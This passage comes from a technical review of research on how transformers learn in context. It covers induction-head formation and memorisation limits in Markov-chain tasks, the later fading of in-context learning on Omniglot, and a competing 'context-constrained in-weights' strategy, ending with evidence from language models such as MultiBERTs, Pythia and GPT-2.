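A second estimate came from counting how many chains each network had memorised. Beyond about 256 chains, the networks could memorise only a fraction of the pool, and that fraction fell steadily as the pool grew. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations, and no finite run can prove that a network would never start to memorise. But the two estimates come from different measurements and are reasonably close.

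To find out what limits memorising, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that contained only the task recognition head. It received neighbouring states directly, averaged their vectors and could not form an induction head. They looked for the pool size at which this network stopped doing better than an ideal pair-count generaliser.

The depth of the first MLP, which encodes the pairs, had almost no effect on the limit. Removing one of the two hidden layers from the second MLP lowered the limit by a factor of about ten, and enlarging the task vector raised it steeply. The bottleneck therefore seems to lie more in retrieving a chain's transition probabilities than in recognising the chain.

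These results help reconcile the explanations based on speed and on capacity in earlier work on task diversity. Speed determines whether the induction head forms at all, and capacity determines whether memorising can eventually replace it:

| Chains in the pool | Course of training after the single-count stage |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises, first from single counts and then from pairs |
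| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms an induction head, then shifts to memorising from pairs |
| More than about 7,000 | Forms an induction head and, by extrapolation, keeps it |

The numbers apply only to this network and these chains. Park and colleagues' wider network, for example, needed far more chains to generalise.

### Generalising without an induction head

The circuit that recognises chains can also generalise. A ten-state transition matrix has 100 entries. When the task vector in the smaller network had about 100 dimensions and the pool was very large, the network predicted new chains almost as well as an ideal pair-count generaliser. The task vector could then carry the transition statistics themselves, and the second MLP could read the relevant ones.

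With small pools, the same network memorised even when its task vector was large enough to hold the full matrix, so the data determined how the network used the circuit. Gibson and colleagues found the same in the full transformer when they forced its second attention layer to attend uniformly, which rules out an induction head. All four phases still appeared once the network's vectors had about 100 dimensions.

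An induction head needs much less room because it retrieves only the successors of the current state. But a network without one may still be able to learn in context. Gibson and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks could also encode pairs, average them and decode the result, which may let them learn in context without attention heads.

### How the induction head starts to form

While a network predicts from counts of single states, both attention layers are nearly uniform. Attention to the previous state and matching depend on each other, so a simple calculation of averages suggests that neither would start to grow alone. The calculation also doesn't explain why both would grow in the positive direction, since two negative changes would lower the loss equally well at first.

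To explain what starts the process, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to eight numbers plus a set of position preferences. They assumed an unlimited supply of chains, which made memorising impossible. Two quantities dominated the reduced network's training, and in the notation of the earlier theories they are $\alpha$ for attention to the previous state and $\beta$ for matching. Two weak statistical biases in the sequences push each of them slightly in the right direction.

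The first bias acts on $\alpha$. The state before the current one is slightly more likely than average to come next. In random ten-state chains, the probability of returning to the same state after two steps is 10.8% on average, compared with 10% if the steps were unrelated. Attending to the previous state therefore improves predictions a little even without an induction head.

The second bias acts on $\beta$. Suppose that B often follows A and that the current state is A. At earlier occurrences of B, the uniform average from the first layer contains slightly too much A, because an A often came just before. A second layer that looks for A in these averages will attend slightly more to B, which is the likely next state. The excess at position *i* is proportional to 1/*i*, and adding it up over a sequence of *N* states gives

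$$H_N = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N \approx \ln N + 0.58.$$

Near the plateau, the two quantities grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N}.$$

Here *I* is a positive number that measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one, and *F* is the first bias summed over all states, which is about 0.08 for ten states. The factor of 3 appears because three paths through the network initially give the same single-count prediction and contribute equally to the output. One of these paths supplies most of the push on $\alpha$, although the finished induction head does not use it.

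Once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reach about 1, the loss drops sharply, as in Reddy's formula. Because $\beta$ grows faster, it sets the formation time:

$$\tau \propto \frac{N}{\log N}.$$

Doubling the sequence length from 1,024 to 2,048 states makes the head take about 1.8 times as long to form. In the recall task of Muşat and colleagues, doubling the number of pairs made formation take about four times as long. The difference is plausible because the answer appeared only once in their context, while transitions in a Markov chain keep recurring as the sequence grows.

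To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues removed the first bias by redrawing the second-to-last state at random. This broke the short-range correlation but left the rest of the sequence intact. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to training time *t*, while $\alpha$ grew in proportion to $t^2$, because its growth now depended on $\beta$.

The formula for $\tau$ applies when the network predicts only the state after a sequence of fixed length. If it predicts every state in the sequence, as language models do, the formation time should grow in proportion to $N/(\log N)^2$. Both formulas also held for a less simplified transformer that Gibson and colleagues trained using stochastic gradient descent and relative position biases, which are learned numbers, one for each distance between positions, added to the attention scores.

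The theory does not cover other common choices. With AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, formation time hardly depended on sequence length when the network predicted every state, probably because the optimiser rescales small gradients. The predictions also failed with rotary position encoding, which represents position by rotating the queries and keys. Very small starting weights also changed how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grew. The networks that showed the two thresholds used both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the theory suggests why their induction heads could start to form but does not predict when.

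## Why in-context learning fades with longer training

Networks trained on medium-sized pools of Markov chains form an induction head and later replace it with a memorising circuit. Something similar happens on Omniglot. Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, when the networks they had trained only on bursty sequences still copied labels from the context. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning rose to a peak and then declined, which researchers call transience.

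### Training a hundred times longer

The main network had 12 layers and learned 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each. Every sequence in these longer runs was again bursty, so the network could always answer correctly by copying from the context and never needed memory. Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning decline when some contexts lacked the query's character, which is unsurprising because a network can answer those queries only from memory.

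The network's accuracy on training sequences was 100%, and its training loss kept falling while its accuracy on the in-context test fell, so the decline was not visible in the loss. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose very slowly. Repeated data cannot explain the decline in in-context accuracy, because the network saw at most 1.6 billion of the about $10^{27}$ sequences that the characters and drawings allow.

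Singh and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they swapped the labels of two familiar characters in the context, so that copying from the context gave one answer and remembering the training labels gave the other. Networks trained on 1,600 characters never followed the context in more than half of these cases. Networks trained on 12,800 characters mostly followed it at first, then shifted towards memory while the ordinary in-context test still showed no decline.

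In-context learning can also fade when the inputs aren't images. Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with the vectors that LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, uses to represent tokens. They grouped similar tokens into classes of five, such as "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". In-context learning faded on all eight data sets built this way, and sooner than on Omniglot. It was also harder to obtain, and from one random starting point it never appeared.

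### What delays the decline

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as fast |
| Wider network | Higher | Slower |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| 160 drawings per character instead of 20 | Lower | Faster |
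| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipf exponent 2 | Never appears | |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | High | None within the run |

Adding more characters helped in-context learning more than adding more drawings of each character. With 256,000 images in total, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. With 12,800 characters, each one appears an eighth as often, which probably slows memorising.

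Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, found the same dependence in a simpler network, with one attention layer followed by an MLP. The network classified points on a sphere by which of five class vectors was closest. With only two sets of class vectors in the training data, it memorised them immediately. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, it first used the context and then gradually stopped, and with 512 or 2,048 sets, in-context learning was more persistent. Each point and its label shared one token, so the network needed no previous-token head, and fading therefore does not depend on the two-layer induction circuit.

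The benefit of width is less obvious, because wider networks also memorise better. To separate the two abilities, Singh and colleagues trained networks on tasks that could be solved only by copying or only by memorising. Width consistently improved memorising but not copying. They conclude that the two kinds of learning compete for space in the residual stream, and that a wider stream reduces this competition. However, in Park and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, a wider network needed many more chains before it generalised, so extra width does not promote in-context learning in every task.

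L2 regularisation penalises large weights by adding the sum of their squares, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss. With coefficients up to 0.0001, in-context learning no longer declined during the runs, and the little in-weights learning that had developed faded instead. Singh and colleagues infer that copying needs smaller weights than memorising. This is plausible because one matching rule works for every character, while memorising needs a separate association for each. With larger coefficients, in-context learning still faded, and the networks did not learn to memorise either.

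Applying the penalty only to the attention layers did not prevent the decline, but applying it to the MLPs or to the image-processing network reduced the decline. This fits earlier evidence that MLPs store many learned associations. In the biography experiments, however, Kim and colleagues suspected that weight decay had weakened a copying circuit that no longer received much training signal.

### Why abandon a strategy that works?

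A race between copying and memorising explains which develops first, but not why a network stops copying when copying already produces the right answers. One reason is that the training loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If copying gives the correct label a probability of 99% and memorising gives it 99.9%, both answers are correct, but the losses are 0.01 and 0.001 nats. Over millions of steps, even this difference can favour memorising.

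Copying labels from the context may have a lasting disadvantage because softmax attention gives every example some weight, so some wrong labels always enter the average. Singh and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023 but did not test it.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* develops a similar idea into a theory. It describes the network as two predictors joined by a gate:

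$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x) + \big(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\big)\,h(\tilde x).$$

*x* is the query, and $\tilde x$ is the query with its context. The in-weights predictor *g* uses only the query. The in-context predictor *h* averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between inputs.

The ideal gate would choose whichever predictor makes the smaller error on new data. A network cannot measure that error directly, but each training sequence is new when it arrives, so the losses so far are a reasonable estimate. The best gate in hindsight therefore sets $\alpha(\tilde x)=1$ when

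$$\sum_{t:\,\tilde x_t=\tilde x}\big[\ell_t(g)-\ell_t(h)\big] < 0,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss at step *t*, and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that common gradient methods can learn a gate whose average loss approaches that of this best gate.

A calculation from its formulas shows how the choice can change during training. Suppose that the context has four examples of the query's class and four irrelevant ones, and that attention can give a relevant example at most $e^2$, or 7.4, times the weight of an irrelevant one. Apart from a small correction, the in-context predictor then gives the correct label a probability of at most

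$$\frac{4e^2}{4e^2+4} \approx 88\%,$$

however long training lasts. If there are *C* possible labels and the query always has the same one, the in-weights predictor gives it a probability of

$$\frac{N+\tfrac12}{N+\tfrac{C}{2}}$$

after *N* examples. With ten labels, this is 25% after one example, 70% after ten, 88% after 33 and 96% after 100. The context is the better guide at first, and memory overtakes it after about 33 examples.

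Common classes reach that point sooner than rare ones. In the paper's Omniglot runs, each common character had been the query about 200 times within roughly the first 200 steps, while each rare character took about 100,000 steps to reach the same count. In-context learning never appeared on the common characters.

Some results fit the theory well. In a classification task with artificial vectors, in-context learning persisted when the vectors were so noisy that memorising stayed difficult. But with very noisy Omniglot images, the ordinary transformer still lost in-context learning as its training set grew, even though a network trained only to memorise never became more accurate than one trained only on helpful contexts.

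The theory also makes no clear prediction when both predictors can reach zero error, as they could in the 2023 experiments. The paper tested such cases by making every context relevant. In-context learning persisted through millions of steps when each context held one artificial vector, but declined without disappearing when each held two Omniglot images, one of them irrelevant. The irrelevant image may have made copying slightly worse than memory. Because the theory treats the predictors as separate, it also leaves out any parts they share.

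### The strategy that replaces copying

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the decline in a network small enough to analyze part by part. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each, vectors of 64 numbers and no MLPs. Each context contained two labelled characters, one of which was the same character as the query. The training data had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

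They used four tests. In the examples below, training has taught the network that X has label 24, Y has label 25 and Z has label 26. The query is always X.

| Test | Context | Copying from the context | Stored label, limited to labels in the context | Stored label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X: 0, Y: 1 | 0, correct | Guess | No help |
| Pure in-weights | Y: 25, Z: 26 | No help | No help | 24, correct |
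| Context-constrained | Y: 24, Z: 26 | Guess | 24, correct | 24, correct |
| Flip | X: 25, Y: 24 | 25, counted as correct | 24 | 24 |

The fourth column describes a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network uses a stored association to pick the right label, but only from the labels present in the context. A network that has truly memorised the labels would pass both the pure in-weights and context-constrained tests.

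At the end of training, the network passed only the context-constrained test, scoring 98.7% where guessing gives 50%. On the pure in-weights test, it scored 0.08% even after 16 times as much training as in the main run. Chance is 0.008%, so the network could use almost nothing it had memorised without help from the context. CIWL had therefore replaced in-context learning, and the network still relied partly on the context.

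The change was gradual, with both strategies present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The flip test score first rose above 50%, which means copying dominated, and then fell to zero as CIWL replaced copying.

In the 2023 experiments, too, the 12-layer networks did better on the in-weights test when the correct label appeared in the context, even if it was paired with the wrong character. Training encourages this because the correct label always appears in the training contexts.

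### Two strategies, one second layer

In the ordinary induction circuit, the first layer adds information about X to the position of label 24, and a second-layer head uses that information to find the label and copy it.

CIWL uses the same second-layer heads. At the end of training, they attended from X to label 24 regardless of which character was beside that label. Singh and colleagues tested the copying step by fixing how much each head attended to the correct label. More attention to a label made the network more likely to output that label, so the heads were still copying.

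The first-layer heads, which had attended from each label to the preceding character, now attended from the label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads convert each label into a vector typical of its character. Label 24 would then produce something resembling X, and the second layer could match the query to it as before. They could not confirm this directly, but it would explain how the same second layer can serve both strategies.

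They tested the reuse by swapping parts between saved stages of the same run. When they gave earlier stages the final second layer and output weights, the network behaved almost as before at every stage after the initial flat stretch, still copying from the context at first and then switching to CIWL. When they instead fixed the first layer and the input vectors at one stage, the network's strategy stayed almost the same from then on, although the second layer continued to change. The switch therefore happens in the first layer.

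The final network depended on this arrangement, even though a one-layer network learned CIWL just as well. The one-layer network never learned to copy from the context. In the two-layer network, Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, values and queries, one at a time. Accuracy on the context-constrained test fell from 98.7% to 57.5% for the keys, 59.3% for the values and 95.4% for the queries. An induction circuit also needs the first layer's output in the keys, which is one sign that the two strategies share parts.

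### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

Shared parts can also explain why in-context learning appears at all in a network that eventually loses it. Singh and colleagues trained the same network on data with new labels in every sequence, so that only copying worked. Without CIWL as a competitor, the network stayed on a long plateau, whereas copying had developed quickly on the ordinary data, where CIWL was also possible.

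They then repeated the training with new labels but fixed the second layer and output weights at their final values from the ordinary run, and copying now developed rapidly. The earlier clamping experiments similarly shortened the plateau by providing one finished part of an induction circuit, but here that part came from a network that had stopped copying.

That network had used in-context learning earlier, which might have left traces in its second layer. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that CIWL could solve and copying could not. They saved it at many stages and used each saved second layer in a new network that had to learn to copy:

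| Stage of the CIWL-only run | Does copying develop with this second layer? |
|---|---|
| Before about 10 million sequences | No |
| About 10 to 32 million sequences | Yes |
| Later | No |

A CIWL circuit therefore helps copying when it is half-developed, but not once it has fully specialised. The result also shows that the useful second layer can come from a network that never copied.

A related experiment continued training whole networks from the CIWL-only run on the ordinary data, which both strategies can solve. Networks taken from early in that run learned to copy for a while and then returned to CIWL, while those taken later never learned to copy. This may explain why in-context learning failed to appear in many of the original Omniglot experiments with few characters, where CIWL can form before copying has time to develop. In the small network, copying dominated for a time with 12,800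 characters, appeared more weakly with 1,600, and did not appear with 1,600 when each had only five drawings.

Singh and colleagues also tested two other explanations. The first was that CIWL needs copying as a preparatory stage, but when they prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, CIWL developed almost as usual. The second was that the random starting weights already contain the beginnings of a copying circuit. When they switched off the three first-layer heads that had supported copying and trained again from the same starting weights, copying appeared slightly later, using other heads.

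They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory. The strategies cooperate in the second layer, which both can use, and compete in the first, where attention that a head gives to the previous token cannot also go to the current one.

### A loss for two competing circuits

To check whether these interactions are enough to produce the rise and fall, Singh and colleagues built a toy model with no attention and no data. It has four vectors that start at random values and change by gradient descent. The vector *a* represents the first-layer part of copying, and *d* represents the first-layer part of CIWL. Both strategies use *b* and *c*, which represent the shared second layer. In words, the loss is

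(copying error + a constant) × (CIWL error) + a penalty for having both first-layer parts.

In symbols, with asterisks for the correct vectors,

$$\mathcal L = \Big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\Big)\, \lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 +\lambda\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. A strategy's error falls to zero only when the whole product is correct, just as a circuit works only when all its parts are in place.

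Because the two errors are multiplied, either strategy can lower the loss. If $\mu$ were zero, perfecting either one would bring the product to zero. With $\mu$ above zero, perfect copying still leaves a loss of $\mu$ times the CIWL error, so CIWL is better in the long run. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, penalizes keeping both *a* and *d*. CIWL is slower to learn because *d* has 160 entries, while the other vectors have 20 each.

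A version with single numbers shows the course of training. Let all the correct values be 1, let $\mu=\lambda=0.1$, and suppose that the network has already learned *b* and *c*. The loss becomes

$$\big[(1-a)^2+0.1\big](1-d)^2+0.1\,a^2d^2.$$

| Stage | *a* | *d* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Copying only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| CIWL half developed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Copying in decline | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
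| CIWL only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Copying quickly removes most of the loss. Training then increases *d* to reduce the remaining 0.1, and as *d* grows, the penalty pushes *a* back towards zero. The loss falls throughout, including while copying disappears.

In simulations with the full vectors, the copying error fell abruptly and later rose again, as in the transformer. When copying was nearly complete, the CIWL error briefly rose before it fell, an effect Singh and colleagues had not looked for. They went back to the transformer and found the same small bump in its loss on the context-constrained test.

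The toy model shows that the proposed interactions can produce transience. It does not explain why CIWL should be better in the long run, since the experimenters chose $\mu$ themselves.

### Exact copies remove the advantage

When $\mu$ was set to zero, in-context learning no longer faded in the simulations. Copying, the faster strategy, developed first and stayed. This suggested that in-context learning would last if copying could do the task as well as CIWL.

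Singh and colleagues suspected that the matching step put copying at a disadvantage. CIWL matches the query to a label, which is always the same, whereas copying has to match it to another drawing of the character, which varies. They therefore changed the data so that the context contained the exact drawing used as the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training set, so the change did not make CIWL easier.

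In-context learning now persisted, and by the end of training the network followed the context almost every time on the flip test. In a 12-layer network with three exact copies in each context, in-context learning also showed no sign of declining. This second comparison is less conclusive because the same network without exact copies had only partly lost in-context learning when training ended.

Exact copies do not guarantee that in-context learning will persist in every network. In Bratulić and colleagues' three-layer network, it eventually declined despite exact copies. Claims about the very long run are uncertain in general. For example, when Singh and colleagues added MLPs to their two-layer network and used five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and later returned.

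### Networks that reuse their layers

Architecture can also affect how much in-context learning a model keeps. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that grown and looped transformers kept more of it on Omniglot than an ordinary transformer did. The paper suggests that copying or repeating early layers may preserve computations that use the context, making it harder for stored associations to displace them.

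On both Omniglot tests, the grown network had scores close to those of an ordinary four-layer transformer. It started out as one, so beginning with a shallow network may matter more than growing it. The looped network had similar in-context accuracy to the grown one but much weaker memory. It applies the same four layers three times, so it has fewer weights in which to store associations, which may partly explain why it kept using the context.

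The paper also followed individual heads in language models of about 3 billion parameters. The grown model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating a four-layer block. Its twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from only four heads in the original layers. Two of those four already had high prefix-matching scores before the first duplication, and ten of the twelve descended from these two. The early duplications briefly disrupted prefix matching.

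The grown and looped models also relied more on their induction heads. When the researchers removed a large enough share of the strongest ones, few-shot accuracy and the benefit of a longer context fell further in these models than in the ordinary one. They trained only one language model of each kind at each size, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The ordinary model also kept its induction heads, so the comparison does not show that reuse prevents fading in language models.

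### Fading in language models

The 2023 experiments used vectors from language models but did not train any language models. Singh and colleagues wrote at the time that nobody had documented transience in large language models. Researchers have since found that some abilities fade, but not the general collapse of in-context learning that occurs on Omniglot.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied MultiBERTs, a set of masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. They tested whether the models could tell a noun from an adjective by its position in sentences such as "The dog is happy". To read a model's answer, they trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for ordinary nouns and adjectives. In the strictest test, they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so that only the sentence structure could help. They call success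 on this test structural in-context learning.

With random vectors, accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. The advantage of using context on ordinary words faded much more slowly, though it faded faster for common words than for rare ones. When words were swapped, as in "The happy is dog", the models increasingly classified them by their usual type instead of their position. Anand and colleagues also report that structural in-context learning faded in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token.

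The test measures something narrower than few-shot learning. As training makes the vectors of real words more distinctive, random vectors resemble them less, so a model may fail because its input is unlike anything it was trained on. The classifier was also trained on ordinary words, so it may misclassify the model's response to random vectors. Context adds less for common words partly because their own vectors already encode whether they are nouns or adjectives.

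Unfamiliar inputs do seem to be the problem, because making them familiar solved it in small models. Anand and colleagues used a method called active forgetting, which replaced all the token vectors with new random ones every 1,000 steps. The models then handled unseen tokens almost perfectly but lost anything they had stored in the token vectors at each reset. When the resets stopped partway through training, models could memorise common tokens and still use the context for rare and new ones. L2 regularisation did not preserve this ability.

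Anand and colleagues applied a related method to GPT-2 large, a language model that had already been trained. They fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and restoring the original token vectors after every step. The model became much better at simple logical arguments in which one term was a random vector. Ordinary fine-tuning did not have this effect.

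Training a language model to memorise more facts can also weaken its use of the prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on the home cities of eight people. The prompt then placed each person in an invented city, Kjheergg. The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, and gave the memorised city twice and a different invented name twice. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model almost always answered Toronto. The test had only eight questions, and fine-tuning on a few facts is very different from a long pretraining run.

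In-context learning has so far looked more stable in ordinary pretraining. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the benefit of a longer context hardly changed after the induction heads formed. Kim and colleagues found that Pythia came to answer from memory when the prompt contradicted a known capital, but remained good at using invented capitals from the prompt. A model can therefore come to favor memory on familiar facts without losing the ability to learn from the context.

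Text also differs from the laboratory data in ways that should slow or prevent a decline. On Omniglot, the weights can eventually learn everything that the context provides. But a document may introduce a new person, define a term or use a familiar word in an unusual sense. Memorising earlier documents can't supply that information, so in the toy model's terms, memory has no long-run advantage on such passages. Text also contains many exact repetitions, which made copying last longer in the small networks. Its skewed word frequencies help too, as they did in the biography experiments, because context remains useful for predicting rare words. Many language models are also trained with weight decay, although its effect on copying may vary.

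These conditions do not preserve every use of the context equally. Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers increasingly train small models on far more text than usual, to make them cheaper to run, and that such models could lose in-context learning while their loss still improves. An experiment by Anand and colleagues with an artificial language shows how this could go unnoticed. With a Zipf exponent of 1.5, an ordinary small model memorised the common tokens and achieved high overall accuracy but failed completely on the rarest ones, even though the context always contained the information it needed.
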